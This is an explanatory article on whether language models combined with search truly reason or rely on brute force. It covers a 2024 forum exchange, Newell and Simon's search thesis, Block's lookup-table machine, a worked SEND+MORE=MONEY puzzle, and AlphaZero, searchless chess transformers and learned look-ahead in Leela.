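# Language models combined with search: brute force, reasoning and general intelligence

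## The argument, the reply and the terms they use

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next. It writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Many of the strongest AI systems of 2026 go beyond the model's first answer by adding search, which means generating many candidate solutions or steps, evaluating them and carrying on from the better ones. (Looking things up on the web is a different matter, despite the shared word.)

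In such a system, the generator proposes candidates and the verifier judges them. Aletheia, a mathematics system built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, runs a generator, a verifier and a reviser in a loop, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) likens a similar system, Rethlas, to one mathematician working with one referee. Some verifiers deserve much more trust than others. A formal proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from fixed rules. Other systems use a second language model as the verifier, and it can accept a mistake. Danus and Ansatz, two mathematics systems that *Turing Agent* (2026) describes, accept intermediate claims on a language model's review alone.

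People disagree about whether language models combined with search reason or merely try candidates until one passes a check. The second is usually called brute force, which means solving a problem mainly by trying many candidates, with little use of the problem's structure. A method can be more or less brute force, which is one reason the disagreement has lasted. A short 2024 exchange on the internet forum LessWrong contains both positions in a few sentences each.

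### The 2024 exchange

The exchange took place in the comments under a post by Robert Kralisch (2024), *The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture*, which sketched a design for a new kind of AI. In this design, a "Stage" holds a graph of the current scene, whose nodes stand for features of the things present, the agent's goal and its next action. The nodes the system is sure of narrow down what their uncertain neighbours can be, a process Kralisch called constraint satisfaction. For example, when a piece of fruit is in view, the vague goal of finding something to eat becomes the specific goal of walking over to the fruit. He described planning in the same terms. A person's goals for the year limit their plans for each month, which limit their plans for each week, and what they can get done in a day limits the longer plans in turn.

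One commenter took this further. Introspection had led them to think that human reasoning consists largely of two interlocking parts, finding the constraints on a solution and satisfying them. If so, they wrote, AI systems that reach human or superhuman performance by adding search to neural networks are "brute-forcing" reasoning rather than implementing it. They therefore doubted that LLMs with search would amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work, including work nobody prepared it for.

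The respondent agreed with the whole argument, including its scepticism, and accepted that machines might get stuck because they don't handle constraints the way a brain does. But the respondent thought LLMs had learned much of how people reason, including how people search their memories by meaning, which the respondent called semantic search. That would give the models a rough equivalent of constraint satisfaction, since someone who writes the conditions into a query gets back an answer that meets them. The respondent granted that the machine works differently from a brain, but could not think of a problem on which the two gave different results.

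The argument and the reply are closer than they first appear. Neither includes a prediction that LLMs with search will become AGI. They differ on whether it matters that a machine meets constraints in a different way than a person does.

### Finding constraints and satisfying them

Suppose someone is having friends over for dinner. One guest is vegan, one has coeliac disease and cannot eat gluten, and one is allergic to nuts. Once the host knows this, the remaining task is to satisfy the constraints by picking a main course with no animal products, gluten or nuts, such as chickpea and potato curry with rice. The host could find one by checking every recipe in a cookbook against the three conditions, or by turning to the Indian chapter because suitable dishes cluster there. A simple computer program could also find one, given the recipes and their ingredients.

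The host has to find the constraints before listing them. The nut allergy came up once, two years ago, in a story about a wedding. A fourth guest doesn't drink, which the host remembers only when about to add wine to the sauce. The host has only an hour between getting home and the guests arriving, which rules out anything that braises for three hours. None of this is in the cookbook. If the host forgets the allergy, even a perfect search through every recipe ever written can return a dish that puts someone in hospital.

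The two activities mix in practice. *What's General-Purpose Search*, another forum post, describes a person planning a trip to the grocery store. Shops are everywhere but the person's calendar is nearly full, so they choose a time first and then a shop that suits it. Halfway through planning, they realise that frozen food has to go home straight away, so the trip should come at the end of the day. The post calls the calendar a taut constraint, because it rules out most plans, and the location a slack one. It contrasts this approach with "babble and prune", in which the planner produces whole plans and throws out the bad ones.

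Computers have long been good at satisfying constraints once somebody has written them down. Szeider (2026), in the lecture slides *Neurosymbolic AI*, notes that modern SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true) routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. Szeider also observes that non-experts know what they want but not how to write it as constraints. An LLM can often translate for a host who cannot express "no nuts" in formal logic, but translation won't help if the host has forgotten the allergy.

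### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the commenter's argument needs four premises, two of which the commenter left unstated.

1. *Human reasoning consists largely of finding the constraints on a solution and satisfying them.* The commenter's evidence is introspection, which is weak, since people are often wrong about how they reached an answer. A writer called p.b. makes a fuller version of the same case in *Reasoning is not search*, going through a chess combination move by move and reporting very little looking ahead through branching lines of play. That is introspection as well, though at least the moves are there to check it against. Records of many people solving problems would be better. The premise gains if people consider a handful of candidates and spend most of their time working out what a solution must look like. It loses if they mostly guess and check.

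2. *Systems that add search to a neural network get their results by trying many candidates instead.* Here the evidence is countable: how many candidates a system goes through for each problem it solves, compared with a person, and how much ability is left with the search switched off. According to p.b., such systems use orders of magnitude more search than people do. A reader objected that alpha-beta pruning, a standard method in chess programs, skips lines of play that cannot change the choice of move, and so leaves little to search if the program looks at good moves first. p.b., who had programmed the method, replied that people narrow the options using structure specific to the problem in front of them, structure that may be entirely new, and that no existing pruning comes close. A system that did the same would be a counterexample.

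3. *An LLM with search is a system of that kind.* The commenter moved from neural networks in general to LLMs without giving a reason. The step is open to doubt, because an LLM can write out the constraints in words before it proposes anything, which a network that only rates chess positions cannot do. If an LLM's first or second candidate usually passes the check, the premise looks wrong. If success usually arrives on the thousandth, it looks right.

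4. *Trying many candidates will not stretch to the full range of human intellectual work.* Without this premise the conclusion does not follow, since a brute-force system might be clumsy and still do everything. p.b. does state a version of it, granting that brute force may often be enough and suspecting that it won't be for open-ended problems. Systems that excel wherever a cheap verifier exists and stall elsewhere would support the premise. Good results on work with unstated constraints and no cheap check would count against it.

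The fourth premise depends on what people mean by AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it again independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition included learning to solve problems that the systems "didn't know about at the time of their creation". Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with people on ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, and deliberately focus on what a system accomplishes, however it does so. They would also test a model together with its built-in tools, though they admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Under their approach, the search is part of the system being tested, and using brute force does not by itself disqualify the system.

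ARC Prize (2024), which runs a competition on abstract puzzles, disagrees, holding that brute-force search demonstrates skill and not intelligence. Its rules allow two guesses per puzzle and limited computing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also favours judging intelligence by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. It rejects the popular definitions that use humans as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not meaningfully general.

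Even among definitions based only on results, the choice of definition can determine whether a system counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems tested in 2025 failed this standard because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and they had wide knowledge but serious deficits in storing long-term memories. Such a failure has nothing to do with brute force, so evidence that LLMs with search fall short of AGI does not necessarily support the commenter's reason.

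### The reply in premises

The respondent's case depends on semantic search, or retrieving things from memory by their meaning. Burnell and colleagues define semantic memory as keeping track of facts and general information not tied to a particular episode. A host who thinks "filling, no dairy, no wheat" and then thinks of dal has searched semantic memory without going through it in order. The counterpart in an LLM is its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Given the same description, they make "dal" a likely next word.

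5. *By learning from human text, LLMs have copied much of human reasoning, including semantic search.* Similar patterns of success, delay and error in people and models would support this. MIT's *The cost of thinking* reports one such pattern. Researchers led by Evelina Fedorenko at the McGovern Institute studied reasoning models, which are LLMs that developers have trained to write out long workings before they answer. The kinds of problems that demanded the most processing from the models were the ones people take longest over. Fedorenko remarks that the people who build these models don't care whether they work as humans do, which makes the match more interesting. Still, two quite different methods can find the same problems hard. Experiments on how people search their memories come nearer to the respondent's claim.

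6. *When a query contains the constraints, the answer will satisfy them.* This is the easiest premise to test, and in 2024 the evidence was poor. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, gave six models 600 problems each about stacking blocks in a required arrangement. (One model attempted only 500 of the disguised problems.) Without a worked example, Claude 3 Opus did best, with 356 correct plans. The researchers then disguised the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program, and Claude 3 Opus got none right. The constraints were in the query both times. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably retrieving approximate plans, and recommended using LLMs as generators with reliable external verifiers. They also warned against mistaking knowledge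 about plans, such as the usual ingredients of a wedding, for a plan whose steps don't get in each other's way. These models are long out of date and the scores say little about those of 2026, but the disguise remains a good test.

A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows the same failure on a small scale. The answer must be something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model answering directly said "sugar cube" and explained that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model took the clues one by one, tried three candidates (a pencil, coffee beans and a candle), and chose the coffee bean, which met the constraints.

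7. *Matching results are enough, even if the process is different.* This is partly a choice of definition, and Burnell and colleagues make the same choice. What could undermine it is a class of problems on which the difference in process shows up as a difference in results. The respondent conceded not having looked there: every problem that came to mind was one the respondent had already seen solved. Such problems cannot separate meeting constraints from remembering an answer. Plenty of people have written about feeding a vegan and a coeliac at the same table. The respondent added that their own "truly novel problem solving" was rarely used and pretty limited, which is a fair point about the human standard. If most people mostly reuse solutions, a machine that does so matches them most of the time. It would still fail the part of AGI that concerns unprepared work.

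8. *A script that explores the model's knowledge from several angles might do as well as a person on new problems.* The respondent put this tentatively, as something they could not rule out. Developers call such a script scaffolding: software around a model that helps it plan and pursue a goal. For the dinner, it might first ask what hosts tend to forget, then request dishes by cuisine, then start again from the strictest diet, and finally check each suggestion against every condition. The fair comparison is with the same number of plain retries on unfamiliar problems. If plain retries do equally well, the script has only supplied more candidates, and the commenter can call it brute force. If the question about what hosts forget makes the difference, the model has helped to find the constraints.

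*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* raises the same doubt by asking whether LLMs really have a limit on general reasoning, whether larger models will remove it, and, if they won't, whether scaffolding and tools can get around it. By the post's reasoning, a real limit that none of these could overcome would be a reason to doubt forecasts of AGI within a few years.

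## How search works, and what makes it brute force

The most basic kind of search is generate-and-test, which produces candidates and checks each one until one passes. Someone who has forgotten the code to a three-digit padlock has to search this way. There are 1,000 possible codes, and a wrong one gives no hint about the right one, so intelligence doesn't help. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) that whenever solutions are scattered at random among the candidates, one searcher can do better than another only by luck, not by being more intelligent.

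Most problems have more structure than a padlock. Newell and Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, used a school equation as their example. An equation such as 7x + 3 = 5x + 11 can be solved by substituting 0, 1, 2 and so on until the two sides agree, which happens at 4. The usual way is to subtract 5x from both sides, subtract 3 and divide by 2. Each step removes a difference between the current equation and the form "x = a number", a technique that Newell and Simon call means-ends analysis. They count this as search too, though an odd kind with only one branch to follow.

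If a problem takes d steps and has b options at each, there are b^d possible paths, which form a branching tree. Three options at each of four steps make 81 paths, while ten options at each of twenty steps make 10^20, or a hundred billion billion. Every extra step multiplies the work by b, so faster computers help less than you might expect. With ten options per step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

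In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) takes an example from a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. A computer could look for a proof of a mathematical statement by checking all 2^n strings of n binary symbols. If n is 1,000, Aaronson remarks, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the computer finishes. Gödel wanted to know whether a much faster method exists.

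Programmers have several ways to search less of the tree. With backtracking, a program makes one choice at a time and checks whether the partial solution can still work. If it can't, the program returns to the last choice with untried options, like someone in a maze who turns back at a dead end. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for which options to try first, such as paths that lead towards the exit. It usually saves time but is sometimes wrong. Constraint propagation uses one condition to rule out options elsewhere before the program tries them. An arithmetic puzzle from 1924 is small enough to illustrate all three.

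### SEND + MORE = MONEY

Henry Dudeney published the puzzle in *The Strand Magazine*. Each letter stands for a different digit, no number starts with zero, and the sum has to be correct:

```
    S E N D
 +  M O R E
 ----------
  M O N E Y
```

If each of the eight letters could be any of the ten digits, there would be 10^8 candidates, the figure that Schulte and Smolka (2003) give for naive generate-and-test in *Example: Send More Money*. Requiring each letter to have a different digit cuts this to 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,814,400. A computer checking a million candidates a second would finish in under two seconds. A person checking one a minute without stopping would need about three and a half years.

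Backtracking already helps a lot. Suppose a program starts with the right-hand column and picks D = 2, E = 3 and Y = 4. Since 2 + 3 is not 4, it can reject this choice before assigning the other five letters, eliminating 2,520 candidates with one check.

A person working by hand does better by thinking about the carries. No column can carry more than 1 into the next, because two digits and a carry add up to at most 19.

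1. M is whatever the thousands column (S + M) carries. It cannot be 0, so M = 1.
2. The thousands column therefore has to reach at least 10. Even with S = 9 and a carry coming in, it reaches only 11, so O is 0 or 1. M is already 1, so O = 0.
3. The hundreds column adds E, 0 and perhaps a carry, and gives N. It could only pass a carry on if E were 9 and a carry came in, and then N would be 0, the same as O. So it passes nothing on, S + 1 = 10, and S = 9.
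4. If no carry came into the hundreds column, N would equal E. So one did, and N = E + 1.
5. That carry came from the tens column, so N + R, plus any carry from the units, equals E + 10. Putting E + 1 in place of N leaves R plus the possible carry equal to 9. R cannot be 9, because S is. So R = 8, and the units column carries 1.
6. In the units column, then, D + E = Y + 10. Y is at least 2, since 0 and 1 have gone, so D + E is at least 12. From the remaining digits, 2 to 7, only 5 with 7 and 6 with 7 add up to that much. Either letter can be the larger, which leaves four pairs of values for D and E.

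It is now quickest to try the four remaining pairs. If E is 7, then N is 8, the same as R, which rules out two pairs. If E is 6 and D is 7, then N is also 7, which rules out a third. The last pair, D = 7 and E = 5, gives N = 6 and Y = 2, so the answer is 9567 + 1085 = 10652. Reasoning reduced 1,814,400 candidates to four, and generate-and-test found the solution among them.

A computer can do much the same without any notion of carrying. In teaching slides on the puzzle, Helmut Simonis, in *Basic Constraint Reasoning*, gives a constraint-solving program the whole sum as one equation. Collecting the terms turns it into

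1000S + 91E + 10R + D = 9000M + 900O + 90N + Y.

The left side is at most 9,918, its value when every letter is 9. The right side is at least 9,000, because M is at least 1. M must be 1, since 2 would make the right side at least 18,000. O is then at most 1, and because M is already 1, O must be 0. S must be 9, because the other letters on the left contribute at most 918. The program feeds each result back into the equation and narrows the ranges until they stop changing. By then E can only be 4, 5, 6 or 7.

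At this point the program guesses that E = 4. The two sides can then be equal only at 452, which would require R and D both to be 8. After this one wrong guess, the program backtracks and tries E = 5, and propagation fills in everything else.

Small choices affect how much guessing remains. Strasheela's *Constraint Programming*, a page of software documentation, reports six dead ends on this puzzle with a naive order of guessing and three with the "first fail" heuristic, which guesses next at the letter with the fewest digits left. Simonis also rewrote the sum as separate columns with carries, the way a person would, but this left the program with seven values of E to consider instead of four. The person in step 4 combined two facts, that N is E plus a possible carry and that N is not E. The program processes each constraint separately, and one constraint affects another only through the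 values it removes.

Propagation looks like reasoning, and it is also an algorithm. *Finite Domain Constraint Programming Systems* (Schulte and Carlsson, 2006) describes how these systems turn each constraint into a small piece of software called a propagator and use an engine to coordinate the propagators. Working out that M = 1 is as mechanical as trying M = 1 to see what happens, and the program alternates between deduction and trial. So it makes little sense to ask whether a system reasons or searches, because it can do both.

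### Newell and Simon's thesis

Newell and Simon went further and argued that intelligence in problem solving consists of searching well. Under their heuristic search hypothesis, people and computers both solve problems by generating symbolic structures and modifying them until one passes the test for a solution. Both have to work this way because their time and memory are limited. Newell and Simon offered the hypothesis as a generalisation from twenty years of building programs and admitted that they had no proof.

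On this view, a system that searches more is not more intelligent. They wrote that something is a problem because it would take a large search if one did not apply enough intelligence to it. Chess was their main example. Programs of the time grew trees of up to a million branches or more, while the strongest human players seldom went beyond a hundred. The players kept their trees small mostly by considering very few moves at each point, and much less by looking fewer moves ahead. The b^d formula shows the effect of considering fewer moves. With 30 options at each of four steps there are 810,000 paths, and with three options there are 81.

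The sceptical commenter of 2024 could quote Newell and Simon's warning against using a computer's brute force to make up for the ignorance of its generator. But Newell and Simon would not have accepted that adding search to a neural network shows the result doesn't reason. They would have asked how good the network's suggestions were. They also underrated brute force in chess. They thought it an unpromising route to good play, though nothing in theory ruled it out. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with an enormous amount of search.

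Newell and Simon described other ways to reduce search, including recognition. By an estimate they cite, a chess master remembers about 50,000 patterns, and seeing one brings a suitable move to mind. This is similar to the respondent's idea that a model can retrieve an answer by meaning instead of searching for it. Newell and Simon thought such knowledge would matter most in fields too irregular for a neat mathematical description.

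A better description of a problem can even make search unnecessary. A chessboard has 64 squares, so 32 dominoes, each covering two squares, cover it exactly. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. Showing this by trying every arrangement would take enormous patience, but the colours of the squares give a short proof. Every domino covers one square of each colour, and opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and only 30 of the other. Aaronson gives a similar case, in which 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with one to a hole. He wrote that the logic solvers of 2011, given this problem as a formula, would try one placement after another for an exponential number of steps, without detecting the overall reason why none can work.

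Newell and Simon suspected that thinking of the colours might itself be a search through possible descriptions of the problem, and called this largely unexplored territory. If algebra with one branch is search, and so is having a new idea, it is hard to think of any problem solving that wouldn't be, which makes their hypothesis difficult to refute. Their narrower claim, that a system's intelligence shows in how much search it avoids, is easier to test because one can count the candidates it considers.

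### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that gives excellent answers by a very stupid method. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is very large but finite. A large team of programmers goes through them all, keeps those in which one party's lines are sensible throughout, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and loads them onto the machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that starts with all three lines so far, and so on.

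The machine could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

He objected to the machine because its processing was so elementary, but he did not conclude that an intelligent process must be human. Suppose we met Martians, traded with them and enjoyed their films, and then learned that their minds worked very differently from ours. He wrote that it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they were not intelligent after all.

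The size of the machine's memory is again b^d. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block argued that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means.

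Aaronson thinks the size matters, for a different purpose. He was mainly arguing against the physicist Roger Penrose, who claims that no computer could even simulate a human mind. Aaronson points out that some lookup table always could, so anyone who thinks it impossible has to argue about the resources required. The resources a lookup table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He also describes how critics replied to the Chinese Room, a related thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. They said that a table too big for the universe is a fiction, and that to explain how a program small enough to exist could talk just as well, one would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting, but doesn't take a position on whether compactness is what separates a mind from a table.

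His lecture notes on Penrose, *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, compare a lookup table to a scientific theory that just lists all the data so far. Such a theory fits perfectly, but it is as long as the data, so there's no reason to expect it to predict anything new. A program much shorter than the list has to exploit some pattern in it, and that pattern may continue in new data.

An LLM with ten trillion weights cannot store 10^1500 conversations, so one that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up is not Block's machine. It could still have memorised the common problems and their answers, which would be enough to do well on many tests. Kambhampati and colleagues disguised the names in their block-stacking problems to check for this kind of memorisation.

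When Block presented an earlier version of his argument in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested rescuing the behavioural definition by adding a condition that drew on Newell and Simon. Intelligence would be the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts the exponential explosion of search. Block asked what "averts" means. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people may not meet the condition, since human thinking may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, a smaller version of his machine, with fewer stored conversations and a set of tricks, might meet the condition.

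The dilemma is a problem for defining intelligence, but much less of one for comparing systems, because we can measure how large a problem each method can handle before the explosion makes it fail. A method that can handle eight letters but fails at ten is usefully different from one that can handle eighty.

### Same results, different process

Block tells a story that bears on the respondent's view that a different process does not matter if the results are the same. He says he has it on good authority that the story is true. A man he calls Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. Jones copies the first grandmaster's move in his game against the second, then plays the second grandmaster's reply against the first. He plays brilliant chess in both games, using a method he got from a comic book.

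Jones's moves alone can't be told apart from a grandmaster's, but the difference becomes obvious if one of the opponents leaves. Block's machine has similar limits. It runs out of replies after an hour, and it can't reliably answer questions about this morning's news if its programmers finished last year.

For SEND + MORE = MONEY, trying all 1,814,400 assignments gives the same answer as reasoning about carries, and a computer can do either in almost no time. But a similar puzzle with twenty letters, in a number system with twenty digits, has about 2.4 billion billion assignments, and trying them all at a million a second would take some 77,000 years. Reasoning from the carries could solve it in a reasonable time, though it might also get stuck, since some of these puzzles are very hard for every known method.

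The respondent's claim is right about some uses and wrong about others. A courier company that wants a good route for tomorrow's forty parcels has no reason to care how the software finds it. But a claim that a system is AGI covers problems nobody has listed yet, so how the system finds answers is evidence of how it will do on them. A method will fail if it relies on having seen an answer that nobody has seen yet, or on trying every option when there are too many to try.

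It is only evidence, though, as the Martians show. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a philosophical reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. If that is right, enough well-chosen questions would always expose such a machine, without any need to look inside. But in practice a tester has time for a few thousand questions at most, and knowing how a system works helps in choosing them. For example, anyone who knew Jones's method would ask him to play a single game.

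### Three tests

Knowing that a system uses search settles very little, since a padlock guesser and a grandmaster both do. Three tests are more informative.

One is the number of candidates a system tries for each problem it solves, relative to the size of the search space. Going through the assignments for SEND + MORE = MONEY in random order takes about 907,000 attempts on average, while Simonis's program tried two values of E. The size of the space matters because a thousand attempts on a three-digit padlock is pure brute force, while a thousand attempts at a proof, out of 2^1000 possible strings, would be extremely selective. A low count can also be misleading when a system does its work outside the search. Propagation uses computing time to rule out candidates, and Block's machine hardly searches at all because its programmers did everything beforehand.

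Another test is whether the method works on unfamiliar problems. Block's machine fails this test. Reasoning about carries works on other addition puzzles, and the broader habit of starting where the options are fewest also works outside arithmetic. François Chollet, who devised the puzzles behind ARC Prize, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which makes this test central. The test is hard to apply to LLMs because they are trained on much of the internet, which makes it difficult to know which problems are unfamiliar to them. Using new problems or disguised versions of old ones helps.

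The remaining test is whether the system finds the constraints itself. Simonis tried leaving out the rule that numbers don't start with zero, which he notes the puzzle does not explicitly state. The program then returned many more solutions, including 2817 + 0368 = 03185, which is correct arithmetic with a different digit for every letter. Most people would reject this solution because nobody writes numbers that way, but that convention was no longer in the program. Simonis observes that it was now solving a different problem. He had also chosen the variables, written the equation and decided whether to split it into columns. A constraint solver like this one searches very efficiently and can be used on any puzzle stated in its language, but a person has to work out the constraints first.

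## Neural networks with search in board games

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. According to *Deep Blue*, a page of IBM's company history, the computer played well because of "brute force computing power" and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. It also contained a good deal of human knowledge. IBM's team hired grandmasters as advisers and improved its endgame databases and its formula for judging positions.

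The same approach did badly at Go, where a player often has more than 200 possible moves and nobody had written a good formula for judging who is ahead. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, replaced the formula with neural networks. Its program AlphaGo, which had first learned from human games, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero then learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

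### How AlphaZero chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value that predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The same network therefore acts as both generator and verifier, though its evaluations are only estimates.

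The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round, or simulation, starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position once, and the program adds the result to a running average for each move along the path.

At each point the program has to decide which move to follow. It uses a rule known as PUCT, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues set out in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program follows the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the move's average value so far and U is a bonus:

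```
U = c × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + N)
```

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have already gone through it, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1 and 25 simulations have gone through a position with three moves:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 16 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
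| B | 0.30 | 8 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The next simulation goes through B, although the network preferred A. Suppose it finds a strong reply for the opponent, and the new position is worth only −0.30. B's average drops to 0.10 and its total to 0.25, so the following simulation goes back to A. C looks bad and gets few visits, but its bonus grows slowly while the program searches other moves, so the program will eventually try it again. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

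### How the search trains the network

The network starts with random weights, so its first probabilities are worthless. It improves by learning to predict what the search will conclude. During training AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move. If 400 of them went through A, 1,160 through B and 40 through C, the training targets would be 25%, 72.5% and 2.5%, in place of the network's 60%, 30% and 10%. The network also learns to predict who won the game. Training reduces a single measure of error:

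```
error = (z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖²
```

The first term is large when the predicted value v is far from the actual result z. The second is large when the network's probabilities p differ from the search probabilities π. The last penalizes large weights θ, and the constant k sets the strength of the penalty.

Better probabilities let the same number of simulations find better moves, which the network is then trained to predict. After three days of this training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, though DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72.

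### Positions per move

| Player | Positions per second | Positions for one move |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 200 million | 36 billion in three minutes |
| Stockfish, in the AlphaZero match | 70 million | 4.2 billion in one minute |
| AlphaZero | 80,000 | 4.8 million in one minute |
| Strong human player | – | seldom more than about 100 |

AlphaZero searched nearly 900 times fewer positions than Stockfish and still won. Silver and colleagues called this "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search", but AlphaZero still examined about 48,000 times as many positions as the human figure, which comes from the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's studies of chess players. Other psychologists, who gave players harder positions, have recorded totals up to ten times higher, but AlphaZero's total would still be several thousand times larger than those. By this measure, the sceptical commenter was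 right that such systems try far more candidates than people do.

The number of positions searched also makes AlphaZero look more efficient than it was. AlphaZero ran a large neural network on every position, while the 2017 version of Stockfish used a quick handwritten formula, so much of AlphaZero's computation took place within each evaluation.

### Playing without search

Testing a program without search shows how much of its ability comes from the network. On the Elo scale used to rate Go programs, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it played the move to which its network assigned the highest probability. The network alone was nearly as strong as the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which had a rating of 3,144 and used search running on 176 graphics processors.

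In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built a chess program that plays without tree search. They used Stockfish, a chess engine, to make 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to predict these estimates. To play, the program rates each legal move once and picks the best. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the program might evaluate fewer candidates than a human expert.

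The network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues called this grandmaster level. The network is very strong by ordinary standards, but *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the term because the network rated only 2,299 against other programs and nobody has tested such networks in slow games.

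Search still helps. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero rose from 1,992 to 2,470 with 400 simulations per move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that works like AlphaZero, rose from 2,418 to 2,858. (The lower figures come from looking one move ahead and using the network's value.)

The searchless player learned from Stockfish, which does search, and whose estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. This is a little like Block's conversation machine, whose programmers did all the work beforehand, but the transformer is not a lookup table. Nearly every chess game soon reaches a position that nobody has recorded, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network must have learned something general about chess from Stockfish's search.

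What a neural network learns is sometimes more useful than further search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives the example of a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out however long the stronger side tries to break through. A Leela network chose the only move that draws and evaluated the position as a draw. A program that can't recognize a fortress could search line after line without establishing that none of them breaks through, much as it could try one arrangement of dominoes after another on the cut chessboard without establishing that none of them covers it.

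### Look-ahead inside Leela

A network that plays well without a search program might still do some searching internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's network with its external search removed. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker network couldn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

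If the network only recognised promising knight sacrifices, h4, the destination of the third move, should not matter much to its first move. To test this, the researchers altered the position slightly in a way that affected which move was best. They ran the network on both versions and copied its internal activity at one square from the altered version into the original. Copying the activity at the third move's destination lowered the odds of the correct first move by an average amount that would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Most other squares had a much smaller effect.

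They also found a part of the network that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this part to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, did as much damage as lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18%. A simple classifier using the network's internal activity identified the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

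This is good evidence that the network uses information about a future move to choose the present one, but weaker evidence of search. A tree search compares several lines of play, and Jenner and colleagues tested only whether the network follows one. Many of the lines they tested are also nearly forced, so a network trained on the results of millions of searches might recognise the whole sequence at once, as a player recognises a standard checkmate.

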